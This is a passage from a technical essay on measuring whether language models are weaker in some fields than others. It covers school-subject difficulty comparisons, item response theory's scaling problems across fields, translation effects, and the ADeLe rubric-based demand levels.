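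Students who took both chemistry and art now averaged 4.50 in chemistry and 5.37 in art, and the results for mathematics and physics were similar. Kelly's method rated art 0.86 of a grade easier than the other subjects, even though the true difference was zero.

The error arises because art has less in common with the other three subjects. A student who is weak in chemistry is usually weak in mathematics and physics too, so art is likely to be one of their two best subjects. Students who take art are therefore weaker in their other subject than students who take two sciences, or a science and mathematics. Comparing each student's two grades doesn't remove this bias, because the students took art when they were relatively good at it.

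The simulation also casts doubt on using correlations between subjects to check whether they measure a common ability. Art grades correlated with grades in the other subjects at 0.48 among all 10,000 students, but at about 0.75 among students who took both subjects. With real exam data, analysts can calculate the correlation only for students who took both, so subjects can seem to have more in common than they do.

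Real students don't know which subjects they will do best in, and they also choose for other reasons, such as career plans. At GCSE, nearly everyone takes English and mathematics, which should limit the problem. Bramley still expects a less popular subject to look too easy if students choose it because they are good at it and if results in it correlate poorly with results in the common subjects. The bias can also go the other way, as in an example Coe takes from earlier work by Pollitt, where mathematics looks harder than it is because the students who take it are relatively weak at it.

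### Whether the subjects share anything to compare

Many critics reject comparing subjects on one scale. Physics and art require different abilities, so the question of which is harder may have no answer. Two of these critics, Goldstein and Cresswell, pointed out that one could make a spelling test and an English degree equally hard to pass, but nobody would call them equivalent.

A single scale can give implausible results. In a Dutch study that Bramley describes, researchers predicted the grades that students would have got in subjects they didn't take, using a model that assumed each student had a single ability. It predicted that science students would do nearly as well in French and German as language students actually did, although the science students had clearly done worse in the compulsory Dutch and English exams. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers allowed for several abilities.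 Latin came out as the easiest subject in both models, but in England it was among the hardest. These difficulty estimates may therefore reflect who takes Latin and how each country teaches and grades it, as well as the subject itself.

Critics also argue that low grades may reflect teaching time or motivation, but there is little evidence that these explain the differences. Coe once suggested that Latin grades might be low because too little time was spent teaching it. The Cambridge School Classics Project (CSCP) replied that Latin teachers were giving an average of 100 hours more than recommended in non-selective schools and 160 hours more in selective ones. That weakens Coe's explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the recommended time might be too short.

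Coe replies to the critics that a comparison needs only a stated linking construct, meaning something that both exams measure to some extent. If the construct is general academic ability, calling mathematics harder than English means only that a given grade in mathematics indicates more of that ability, even if the subjects differ in every other way.

Coe illustrates this with a university admissions tutor in history choosing between two applicants with the same grades, one with an A level in psychology and the other in chemistry. Over ten years, students averaged 0.9 of a grade higher in psychology than comparable students did in chemistry. Psychology students may have had better teaching or a special talent for the subject, but neither would necessarily help them study history. The tutor can therefore reasonably discount the psychology grade without knowing why psychology grades are higher.

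This defends a narrow claim well, but nobody defines general academic ability before the analysis. Ofqual notes that the exams in the model determine what the ability means, and that subjects that correlate highly with one another are likely to dominate it. Bramley adds that removing subjects that don't fit doesn't test whether a common ability exists, because the analyst assumes that it does and discards the evidence against it.

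The defence is also less useful for explaining a language model's errors. The admissions tutor wants a prediction and can ignore why grades differ, but someone studying weak oversight wants to know why error rates differ. How long people are taught a subject has little to do with how much a model has read about it. Correct answers to law questions might indicate high general ability in people only because few people study law, while a model trained on a lot of legal text could answer the same questions easily. An analyst who adjusted for how difficult people find those questions would expect too many errors from the model in law and might miss a real effect of oversight.

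### What a study of models needs to collect

The most direct way to compare the difficulty of questions from different fields is to have the same people answer them all. Suppose physicists and lawyers all answer the same physics and law questions, with the following invented results, corrected for guessing.

| | Physics questions | Law questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 60% | 30% |
| Lawyers | 10% | 60% |

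Each group gets 60% in its own field, but the lawyers do much worse in physics than the physicists do in law. The physics questions are 1.25 logits easier than the law questions for physicists and 2.60 logits harder for lawyers. If training in either field raises people's log-odds in their own field by the same amount, the effect of training cancels when the analyst averages the two comparisons, and the physics questions are (2.60 − 1.25)/2 = 0.68 logits harder. In the regression example, with physics as field B, adjusting for this difference would reduce the model's disadvantage from 0.4 logits to about 0.06.

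The result depends heavily on the assumption about training. If legal training raised lawyers' log-odds in law by 1.35 logits more than physics training raised physicists' log-odds in physics, the two sets of questions would be equally hard. The four percentages aren't enough to determine which assumption is true. A study should also record how long each person has studied each field, and ideally include people at several stages of training, so that analysts can estimate how much training helps in each field.

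Low scores outside people's own fields also make the estimate less reliable, because near zero a small error in the percentage becomes a large error in log-odds. If the lawyers had known 5% of the physics answers instead of 10%, the estimated difference in difficulty would have risen from 0.68 to 1.05 logits. The questions should therefore include some that outsiders can answer. Testing people trained in both fields, such as patent lawyers with physics degrees, avoids this problem, but they are rare and probably atypical, like the students who took both physics and media studies.

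Bramley's simulation suggests that researchers should assign fields to participants instead of letting them choose. Letting people pick their own quizzes on a website would recreate the bias, since they would tend to pick the fields they are best at. Assigned participants may still try harder in some fields than others, so researchers should pay the same amount for a correct answer in every field and record how long people spend on each question.

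If experts can't answer questions outside their own field, researchers could give experts from both fields a common test and match them on their scores, as Ofqual does with primary school scores. The test should predict performance about equally well in both fields. A test of quantitative reasoning would probably predict performance better in physics than in law, so physicists and lawyers with the same score might still differ in the ability that matters for law.

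Researchers should also say beforehand which ability is supposed to link the fields, and publish each person's answers so that others can check whether people who do well in one field tend to do well in the other. The estimates should be reasonably similar for men and women and for people with different training. If they differ as much as in the table, an average may not describe anyone. Bramley argues that "not comparable" is a reasonable outcome when comparing school subjects, and it would be equally reasonable for two fields in a benchmark.

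## Item response theory and the need for an anchor between fields

Few lawyers can answer physics questions, which makes it hard to put law and physics on one scale using human test takers. Language models can answer every question in both fields. Item response theory can estimate ability and difficulty from the models' answers alone, but it needs an outside assumption to distinguish a field with hard questions from a field in which every model is weak.

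### The one-, two- and three-parameter models

The most common versions of the theory use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns log-odds x into a probability. In the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, the probability P that test taker j answers question i correctly is

P = σ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

where θⱼ is the test taker's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty, both in logits. If they are equal, the test taker has a 50% chance.

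The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, aᵢ, which is always positive:

P = σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))

When aᵢ is high, the chance of success rises steeply as ability passes bᵢ. When aᵢ is close to zero, able test takers do hardly better than weak ones, which can indicate a wrong answer key. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) describes a method of choosing test questions that favours high discrimination. It picked an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions per 100 from MMLU, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

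The three-parameter model adds cᵢ, the chance that a test taker with very low ability answers correctly, usually by guessing:

P = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Under the one-parameter model, a language model with ability 1 has a σ(1 − 0.5) = 62% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 0.5. If the question has a discrimination of 2, the chance is σ(2 × 0.5) = 73%. If it also has four options and a guessing parameter of 0.25, the chance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73 = 80%.

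The extra parameters usually improve the fit but can make comparisons less reliable. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted all three versions to the answers of about 100 language models on two translated benchmarks. The two-parameter version fitted better than the one-parameter version on all 53 sets of answers. But discrimination had an average rank correlation of only about 0.1 between languages, compared with about 0.5 for difficulty in the one-parameter version. How sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones seems to depend largely on its wording.

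### Estimating a model's ability from human difficulties

Researchers can estimate how difficult questions are from people's answers, then use those difficulties to estimate a language model's ability on the same questions. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* with questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US programme that tests samples of school students. They wanted to know whether models could stand in for students in trials of new teaching software or exam questions.

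The study kept only multiple-choice questions without pictures or tables from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which left 249 in mathematics and 240 in reading, for grades 4, 8 and 12. NAEP publishes the share p of students who answered each question correctly, and the study set the question's difficulty to b = ln((1 − p)/p). For each of 11 models, it found the ability that made the model's right and wrong answers most probable. An ability of 0 represents the average student in that grade and subject. To convert abilities to percentiles, the study assumed that students' abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one logit.

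The models are old by current standards, but the strongest were far above the average student. Llama 3.1 70B was above the 96th percentile in mathematics in every grade and above the 83rd in reading. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, was above the 97th percentile in that subject in every grade but below the average student in reading in grades 8 and 12.

The results for grade 12 show how much an adjustment for difficulty can matter.

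| | Mathematics, correct | Reading, correct | Mathematics, percentile | Reading, percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3% | 85.1% | 95.1 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0% | 83.6% | 96.1 | 83.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.3% | 76.1% | 79.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 83.3% | 64.2% | 97.8 | 43.4 |

The first three models made more errors in mathematics than in reading, but they ranked higher relative to students in mathematics because students found the mathematics questions harder. The model o3-mini scored 7 percentage points lower in mathematics than in reading. Its percentiles correspond to abilities of 1.65 logits in mathematics and 1.11 in reading, so after adjustment it was 0.54 logits better in mathematics.

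That reversal is uncertain for any one model. Grade 12 had only 61 mathematics questions and 67 reading questions, so the standard error of the 0.54-logit difference is around half a logit. The Rasch model also has no guessing parameter, so it counts lucky guesses as ability. The same share of correct guesses implies a higher ability on a hard set of questions than on an easy one. Random answers scored at the 6.7th percentile in grade 12 mathematics but only the 0.9th in reading, so guessing may account for part of the models' apparent advantage in mathematics.

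Estimated ability also depends on the prompt. When Srivatsa and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer like an average fourth-grader, its reading score fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student in every grade and subject.

The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, develops the scores for each subject independently. According to its *NAEP Scale Scores*, results therefore cannot be compared across subjects or grades. Srivatsa and colleagues likewise set the average student to 0 in each subject separately. The table therefore supports the claim that o3-mini ranks higher among twelfth-graders in mathematics than in reading, but not the claim that it is better at mathematics than at reading. If the average twelfth-grader were 0.54 logits better at reading than at mathematics on a common scale, o3-mini would be equally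 good at both.

### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

Most benchmarks have no such data from students, so researchers often estimate difficulty from the answers of many language models instead. Hofmann and colleagues did this with 102 models and six benchmarks, then used the results to choose the questions most informative about each new model's ability. Their estimates on MMLU predicted models' ranks on a related benchmark better than accuracy on fifty times as many random questions did.

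This use requires only the relative difficulties of questions within one benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately because a single fit to all six worked less well. A difficulty of 1 therefore may not mean the same thing in two benchmarks. Questions that none of the 102 models could answer received the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't rank these questions by difficulty, even within a benchmark.

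Comparing fields requires knowing how far apart their difficulties are. The formulas contain ability and difficulty only as the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) says the scale "has no intrinsic origin or unit", so analysts have to choose both. NCES's *NAEP Scales* gives the example of setting the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Within one field the choice is harmless, because any origin gives the same differences between test takers and between questions.

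Now suppose that a model's ability may differ between fields and that each question belongs to one field. Write θⱼf for model j's ability in field f, and add a constant k_f to every ability and every difficulty in that field:

(θⱼf + k_f) − (bᵢ + k_f) = θⱼf − bᵢ

Adding the same constant to the difficulty of every question in a field and to every model's ability in that field doesn't change the predictions, because the constant cancels. Each field can have a different constant, so an analyst could make all physics questions one logit harder and all models one logit better at physics without changing any prediction. Testing more models or adding more questions doesn't determine the constant, because it cancels for them too.

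The two-parameter model also leaves each field's unit of ability undetermined. An analyst can multiply a field's abilities and difficulties by any positive number r, divide its discriminations by r, and get the same predictions. Without a further assumption, one unit of ability in law need not equal one unit in physics.

The same problem arises when physicists answer only physics questions and lawyers only law questions. Linacre (2013, *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*) calls such separate sets of people and questions disconnected subsets. According to its manual (*Subset connectedness*), the Rasch program Winsteps detects such splits and reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions.

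In a language model benchmark, every model has answered every question, so the table has no missing entries that might warn the analyst of a disconnect between fields. The fields become disconnected only when the analyst lets each model have a separate ability in each field.

### When every model does worse in physics

Suppose every model answers 80% of law questions and 60% of physics questions correctly, and all the questions within a field are equally hard. The log-odds of a correct answer are 1.39 in law and 0.41 in physics, a gap of 0.98 logits. Setting the difficulty of the law questions to 0 still leaves many ways to explain the gap.

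| Explanation of the gap | Ability in law | Ability in physics | Difficulty of law | Difficulty of physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All difficulty | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.98 |
| All ability | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.49 |

All three explanations predict exactly 80% in law and 60% in physics. If weak oversight had made every model 0.98 logits worse at physics, the "all ability" explanation would be true, but it would be impossible to tell from the models' answers, however many were collected.

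Analysts often fit one ability per model across all fields, which attributes the whole average gap between fields to question difficulty. A standard maximum-likelihood fit of the Rasch model sets each question's difficulty so that the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. Averaged over the models, the predictions are therefore exactly right in every field, and no average shortfall in physics is left to explain. The average gap would disappear after this adjustment whatever its cause, so its disappearance would not be evidence about oversight.

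The fit can still show that the gap between fields is larger for one model than for another. Suppose two models both get 80% in law, but model X gets 70% in physics and model Y gets 49%. X's gap between the fields is 0.54 logits and Y's is 1.43, which average 0.98. The fit attributes the average to difficulty, but Y's gap is still 0.89 logits larger than X's, whatever the true difficulty of physics. If Y's raters could not check physics answers and X's could, this would be some evidence that oversight matters. The fit would still count any weakness in physics that X and Y shared as difficulty.

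Real models do differ in this way, though not by much. Paquin and Jain gave each of their 1,000 models one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for the other subjects in MMLU. They hid 5% of the answers, about 700,000, and checked whether two abilities per model predicted them better than one. Using two improved the total log-likelihood by 243.6, or 8.2 standard errors above zero. The improvement is almost certainly real, but it averages only about 0.0003 per answer.

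*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a more flexible method. It places models and questions on a two-dimensional map, and the distance between a model and a question affects the predicted chance of a correct answer. Such a map could show that some models do better on law than their overall scores suggest, but not whether models in general are weak at law, because a weakness they all share again looks the same as harder questions.

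Using other measures to explain difficulty within the same fit doesn't necessarily help. Paquin and Jain tried this with several indicators of difficulty, letting their effects vary by field. When they ran the estimation for longer, two of the nine field effects changed sign, and they decided not to report the estimates. They explain that each question also had its own free difficulty term, which absorbed what the indicators would otherwise have explained.

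### What the usual conventions assume

To compare abilities across fields, analysts have to choose values for the missing constants. *Scale Alignment in the Between-Item Multidimensional Partial Credit Model* (Feuerstahler and Wilson, 2021) discusses the options for tests with several parts, such as a mathematics test with separate scores for algebra and geometry.

A common convention sets the average question difficulty to 0 in every part of a test. This assumes the parts are equally hard, and in the example above it would attribute the whole 0.98-logit difference to ability. Feuerstahler and Wilson object that if a test's designers made one part much harder than the rest, an ability of 1 on that part would represent a better performance than an ability of 1 on the others.

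Another convention standardises ability to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every part. It assumes that test takers are equally good at every part on average, and that one standard deviation represents the same amount of ability in each. Under these assumptions, the 0.98 logits count as difficulty.

Delta dimensional alignment fits an item response model to the test results twice, once with a single ability and once with a separate ability for each part of the test. It then shifts and rescales the difficulties from the second fit until each part has the same average and spread of difficulty as in the first. Feuerstahler and Wilson define two parts as aligned when questions with the same share of correct answers have the same difficulty, whichever part they belong to. This definition is sensible for the kind of use they have in mind, such as reporting a child's relative strengths.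 But under it, physics questions count as harder than law questions whenever fewer language models answer them correctly, so the method can't detect a weakness in physics that all the models share.

### People as an anchor

An anchor replaces these conventions with something the analyst has reason to believe is constant. NCES's *Scale Linking and Transformation to the Reporting Metric* describes how NAEP used two kinds of anchor when it moved from paper to computers in 2017. Most of the questions had also appeared in 2015, and NCES used these repeated questions to link the two years. It linked the paper and computer versions using random samples of students from the same schools, who should have been equally able on average.

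The equivalent for law and physics is to give both sets of questions to the same kind of people. Suppose people get 70% of the law questions and 60% of the physics questions right, while the model gets 80% and 60%. The model is 0.54 logits ahead of people in law and level with them in physics. Each of these comparisons uses the questions of only one field, so the unknown constant cancels:

(θ_model + k_f) − (θ_people + k_f) = θ_model − θ_people

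The gap between the fields is 0.98 logits for the model and 0.44 logits for people, a difference of 0.54 logits. This difference measures the model's weakness in physics relative to these people. To interpret it as a weakness in physics as such, the analyst must also assume that the people are equally good at both fields.

Randomly assigning people to questions can't show whether one field's questions are easier or people are better at that field. Winsteps' *Subsets* describes a writing test in which each candidate responds to one of seven prompts. If the prompts were assigned at random, the analyst can set the average ability of each group to the same value and attribute any difference in scores to the prompts. This works because all seven prompts test the same skill. But people randomly assigned to law or physics questions could all be better at law, perhaps because they have more everyday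 experience of it. An analyst who gave both groups the same average ability would then wrongly conclude that the law questions were easier.

A cheaper idea is to use language models as the human group. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, review evidence that models often preserve much of the order of human difficulties but miss their absolute level. In one earlier study, difficulties based on GPT-3.5's answers had a typical error of 1.90 logits, on questions whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. To improve on this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues told models which skills each simulated student had mastered. In their strongest case, which also used information from real students about which combinations of skills were common, this reduced the typical error on a test of 15 fraction problems from 6.31 logits to 0.90.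 That is still nearly as large as the 0.98-logit gap that the anchor is supposed to explain.

### Shared questions as an anchor

A question that requires both law and physics, such as one about a patent dispute, does not anchor the two fields to each other if the same models answer every question. Its own difficulty is unknown, so the missing constant stays undetermined. Suppose success on the patent question depends on the average of a model's abilities in law and physics. The analyst can then raise every ability and difficulty in physics by one logit and the difficulty of the patent question by half a logit without changing any prediction.

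A usable anchor would have two versions, one in each field, that the analyst has reason to believe are equally difficult. For example, the same statistics problem could appear as a question about laboratory measurements and as one about trial evidence. If models did worse on the legal version, the difference could be attributed to lower ability in law. But both versions might mostly test statistics, in which case a model that knew little law might do equally well on both, and the comparison would not show its weakness.

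Translation produces such pairs in large numbers, though they connect languages rather than fields.

### Differences of differences in *The Masked Advantage*

*The Masked Advantage* examines whether models answer questions about a local culture better in English or in the local language. Comparing raw accuracy isn't enough to tell, since a model might have learned more about Greek customs from Greek text and still score worse in Greek because it is better at English.

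The study covered 79 models and 13 locales, with languages including Chinese, French, Telugu and Nepali. Its 2,058 culture-agnostic questions, which require no local knowledge, came from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU. Its 6,093 culture-specific questions came from local exams and benchmarks, with 73 to 1,000 per language. A language model translated the culture-specific questions into English, and native speakers removed the poor translations. The study excluded any model that scored 35% or less on any set.

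The study then fitted a one-parameter model. Each language model had a separate ability for each set of questions in each language, while each question had a single difficulty in all languages. From the abilities, the study calculated three gaps:

- The global gap is ability in the local language minus ability in English on the culture-agnostic questions. It estimates how much better or worse the model handles the language in general.
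- The local gap is the same difference on the culture-specific questions.
- The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the global gap. A positive value means that the local language helps more with cultural questions than the model's general command of the language would predict.

The global gap and the local gap each compare two abilities on the same set of questions, so the difficulty of those questions cancels. The knowledge gap can therefore combine results from the two sets even though nobody knows which set is harder.

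This cancellation matters more than the paper suggests. The solution is not unique, although the paper says it is. The paper fixes the scale by setting the average difficulty of all questions to 0, but an analyst could still raise the difficulties and abilities for the culture-specific questions and lower those for the culture-agnostic ones without changing that average or any prediction. The three gaps would stay the same, but a direct comparison of a model's abilities on the two sets, both in English, would have no fixed value.

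The table gives the average gaps in logits, with the languages grouped by how much text and other data exist for them.

| Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali (least data) | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French (most data) | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

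On culture-agnostic questions, models did better in English than in every local language, by 0.79 logits on average. The local gap was mixed, with the largest advantages for the local language in Chinese (0.48) and French (0.42). The knowledge gap was positive for 98% of the combinations of model and language. In most languages, therefore, models' weaker command of the local language masked its advantage. This masking was weaker for four leading commercial models, which had some of the smallest global gaps and usually answered cultural questions better in the local language even before adjustment.

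The knowledge gap also varied with a model's origin, averaging 1.44 logits in Chinese for models from China and 0.74 for the others. Extra training in a language had less consistent effects. All five models with such training had a positive local gap in their language, but only the three trained for Greek or Polish had a larger knowledge gap than general models.

Item response theory contributed little to these results. Within each set of questions, estimated ability and raw accuracy had an average correlation of 0.996. Converting accuracy to log-odds and subtracting would probably have given nearly the same three gaps, because the design of the comparison makes difficulty cancel.

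The design requires a model's weaker command of a language to lower its performance by the same number of logits on both sets of questions. If the cultural questions are short and factual while the others involve long descriptions, weak Telugu may lower performance less on the cultural ones. The knowledge gap would then be positive even if Telugu gave no better access to cultural knowledge. The study also compares languages and sets of questions, not academic fields, so its figures don't indicate how large a gap between law and physics would be.

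### Whether translation leaves difficulty unchanged

The study's other main assumption is that a question is equally hard in every language. A question has differential item functioning if it is harder in one language than another after allowing for models' overall ability in each.

Dhar and colleagues tested whether questions differ in difficulty between languages for open models of under 20 billion parameters. They used 250 school mathematics problems from the MGSM benchmark in 11 languages and 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven. For each language, they estimated the difficulty of every question with a one-parameter item response model. They chose the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors, and shifted each language's scale until the anchors matched their English difficulties. They then tested whether the difficulty of each remaining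 question still differed from that of its English version by more than chance would explain.

On average, a shift in difficulty affected 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions. Swahili raises the MMLU percentage considerably, with 69.1% of questions affected, compared with an average of 24.3% for the other five languages. The average size of the shift, over all the tested questions, was 1.14 logits for the mathematics problems and 1.50 for MMLU. A shift of 1.50 logits would turn a 50% chance of success into 82% or 18%. With only about 100 models, part of the average shift is probably estimation error.

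The share also varied by field, from 23.5% in the humanities to 45.1% in STEM. This is surprising because the order of questions by difficulty was more consistent across languages in the sciences, including medicine, than in other fields. Both findings could be true if difficulties are more spread out in STEM, since they could then shift further without changing the order of the questions.

The assumption in *The Masked Advantage* is therefore false for many individual questions, but this distorts the three gaps only if the shifts don't cancel. If translation makes about as many questions easier as harder, the average over 2,058 questions will hardly change. Shifts are less likely to cancel in small sets. Japanese has only 73 culture-specific questions, and if they shift as much as the Japanese MMLU questions did, the local gap for Japanese could easily be wrong by 0.2 logits.

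If translation makes most questions harder, the shifts will both increase the knowledge gap instead of cancelling out. The culture-agnostic questions were originally in English, so any loss in translation hurts performance in the local language and lowers the global gap. The culture-specific questions were originally in the local language, so a loss hurts performance in English and raises the local gap. The knowledge gap averages about 0.75 logits across the 13 languages, so a loss of 0.38 logits in each direction would be enough to produce all of it. The native speakers' checks make such a large loss less likely for the culture-specific questions, but the speakers judged whether someone could answer from the English version, not whether it was as easy as the original.

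The test by Dhar and colleagues can't detect this kind of loss. If translation made every question 0.38 logits harder, the anchors would become harder by the same amount, and aligning them with English would remove the shift before the test began. Their method finds questions that changed more or less than the rest. A change that affects all questions equally looks like a change in ability, just as a weakness shared by all models looks like question difficulty.

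A study of oversight could avoid translating between the two fields' scales by testing one model on the same law and physics questions before and after RLHF. If the model's ability rises by 0.54 logits in law and 0.20 in physics, training improved law by 0.34 logits more, regardless of which questions are harder. This would be direct evidence of how training changed the gap between the fields, but it would not measure the gap that existed beforehand. The researchers would also need a reason to attribute the 0.34 logits to the raters, since the training may have differed between the fields in other ways, such as the number of examples.

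## Rating the demands of a question from its text

With a rubric, an analyst can tell how hard a question is before any person or model has answered it, which isn't possible with the methods described so far. A rater reads the question, compares it with written descriptions of more and less demanding questions, and gives it a demand level. The analyst then compares a model's accuracy on law and physics questions of the same level.

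Rating thousands of questions by hand is expensive. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), language models have made the approach practical because they apply rubrics cheaply. An AI system can also answer thousands of questions, so an analyst can estimate its ability from its own answers, without comparing it to other test takers.

### How ADeLe assigns levels

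The main example is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of 16,108 questions that Zhou and colleagues rated with their 18 rubrics. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. Ten easy sums in one question require no more arithmetic skill than a single sum, but they give more chances to make a mistake. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

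The questions come from 20 benchmarks on which models of about GPT-4's strength scored below 75%. They include 362 law questions and 377 physics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question on each rubric. Each prompt included descriptions of the rubric's levels, three example questions per level, and an instruction to reason step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5, where 5 means "5 or above". This produced 289,944 ratings.

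To check them, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per rubric, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote. The paper measures agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by picking levels at random. Researchers usually consider 0.7 acceptable. Across all 18 rubrics, agreement averaged 0.83 among the people before discussion and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's. Agreement varied more on the knowledge rubrics.

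| Area of knowledge | Examples | Agreement among people | Agreement of GPT-4o with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Customary knowledge | Sports players, local traditions | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, philosophy | 0.70 | 0.86 |
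| Applied sciences | Law, medicine, engineering | 0.73 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o's ratings agreed best with people's in the area that includes physics (0.94) and worst in the area that includes law (0.75). Under the index's usual formula, these values correspond to typical differences of about 0.6 and 1.2 levels. Errors of that size weaken the adjustment. If the law questions in a benchmark are harder than the physics questions, some of that difference will remain among questions with the same rating, because the ratings measure difficulty imprecisely.

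### From levels to an ability

Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability separately for each rubric. For knowledge of natural sciences, they first drop every question that has a higher rating on any other rubric. A physics question with a 3 for knowledge and a 5 for logical reasoning goes, since a model that fails it may have failed at the reasoning. They then calculate the model's accuracy at each remaining level and fit a logistic curve, which falls as the level rises. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. (Formally it is the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number if the curve starts close to 100%.)

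The published example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Of the 16,108 questions, 3,785 passed the filter for natural sciences, none of them at level 0 or 1. The curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so the model has an even chance of correctly answering a question at that level. Its chance is higher at level 3 and lower at level 5.

The model answered 62% of these questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone copied the level 5 questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability estimate would still be 4.3. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on the mix of difficulties, which distorted the raw gap in the worked example at the start.

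The method works less well for strong models. To find where a curve crosses 50%, the analyst needs questions that the model usually fails, and ADeLe has few good questions at level 5 or above. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the set correctly, and some models' estimated abilities were above 5. Zhou and colleagues make every curve fall by adding an artificial point, 0% correct at level 20, that carries half the total weight in the fit. The estimated ability of a model that passes most level 5 questions depends heavily on this point. Models in late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so a comparison of their abilities in law and physics might mostly reflect the artificial point. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10 and above, for questions that reach the top of the current one.

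### Abilities by area of knowledge

Zhou and colleagues plotted the abilities of 15 models in all five areas of knowledge. Size mattered most, with very large models showing high abilities and small models, and those trained to imitate larger ones, showing lower abilities. Training models to reason at length improved logical and quantitative reasoning more clearly than knowledge. The largest Llama model was little better than the second-largest in nearly every area.

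Those findings compare models with one another. Comparing one model's abilities in two areas is harder, partly because the curves differ in steepness. The curves for social sciences were the flattest. For example, a model could have an ability of 4 in two areas, but its log-odds of success could fall by 1.5 per level in one and by 0.7 in the other.

| | Steep curve | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at level 2 | 95% | 80% |
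| Accuracy at level 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy at level 5 | 18% | 33% |

The two abilities are equal, but in the area with the flatter curve the model does 15 points worse on level 2 questions and 15 points better on level 5 questions. Because the real curves have different slopes, a model's performance must differ between some areas at the same demand level. But the direction of the gap can depend on the level, so a single ability score per area may hide the gap.

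A gap between fields at equal knowledge levels may still come from other demands, because the filter only stops those demands from exceeding the knowledge level. A physics question at level 4 may also need level 4 calculation, while a history question at level 4 may need none. This imbalance is likely, since ADeLe's ratings for social-science knowledge tend to be negatively correlated with its ratings for quantitative and logical reasoning. A model that was bad at calculation would then appear to have less knowledge of physics than of history.

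*KLEAR* (2026), a project on Korean benchmarks, rates 7,340 questions separately for the knowledge they require, from none to specialised professional knowledge, and for how much the test taker must apply that knowledge to the case described. An analyst could similarly use ADeLe's ratings to compare only questions that match on both knowledge and reasoning.

### Whether level 3 is the same in law and physics

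In item response theory, the answers alone cannot show how much two fields differ in difficulty. A rubric makes the comparison possible by relying on a judgement that level 3 is equally demanding in every field.

Zhou and colleagues based the knowledge levels roughly on stages of education: elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate study. From statistics on how many people reach each stage, they estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They used the same rule of thumb for the other rubrics so that a level would mean the same on every rubric.

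The agreement between GPT-4o and people doesn't test whether a level represents the same difficulty in every field. If the rubric for applied sciences placed every law question one level too high, careful raters would agree perfectly while all making the same error. Llama 3.1 405B scored below 40% at level 5, which is 0.7 levels above its ability, so its log-odds of a correct answer fall by roughly 0.6 per level. Shifting one area by a level would therefore move an accuracy of 50% to about 65% or 35%.

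The rule of thumb also counts obscurity as difficulty. Perhaps 800 people in the world know who runs the bakery in a certain village. That is one person in ten million, which would put the question at level 8, though it is trivial for anyone who lives there. Legal questions have a milder version of this problem, because most people never study law and each country has its own laws.

### Calibrating the levels to the world's population

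Romero and colleagues tested the rule of thumb against people's results. They took text-only questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a British health study and a free set of reasoning tests called ICAR. A language model rated each question with the ADeLe rubrics. None of the tests covered a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers also asked language models to estimate what share of people worldwide would answer each question correctly.

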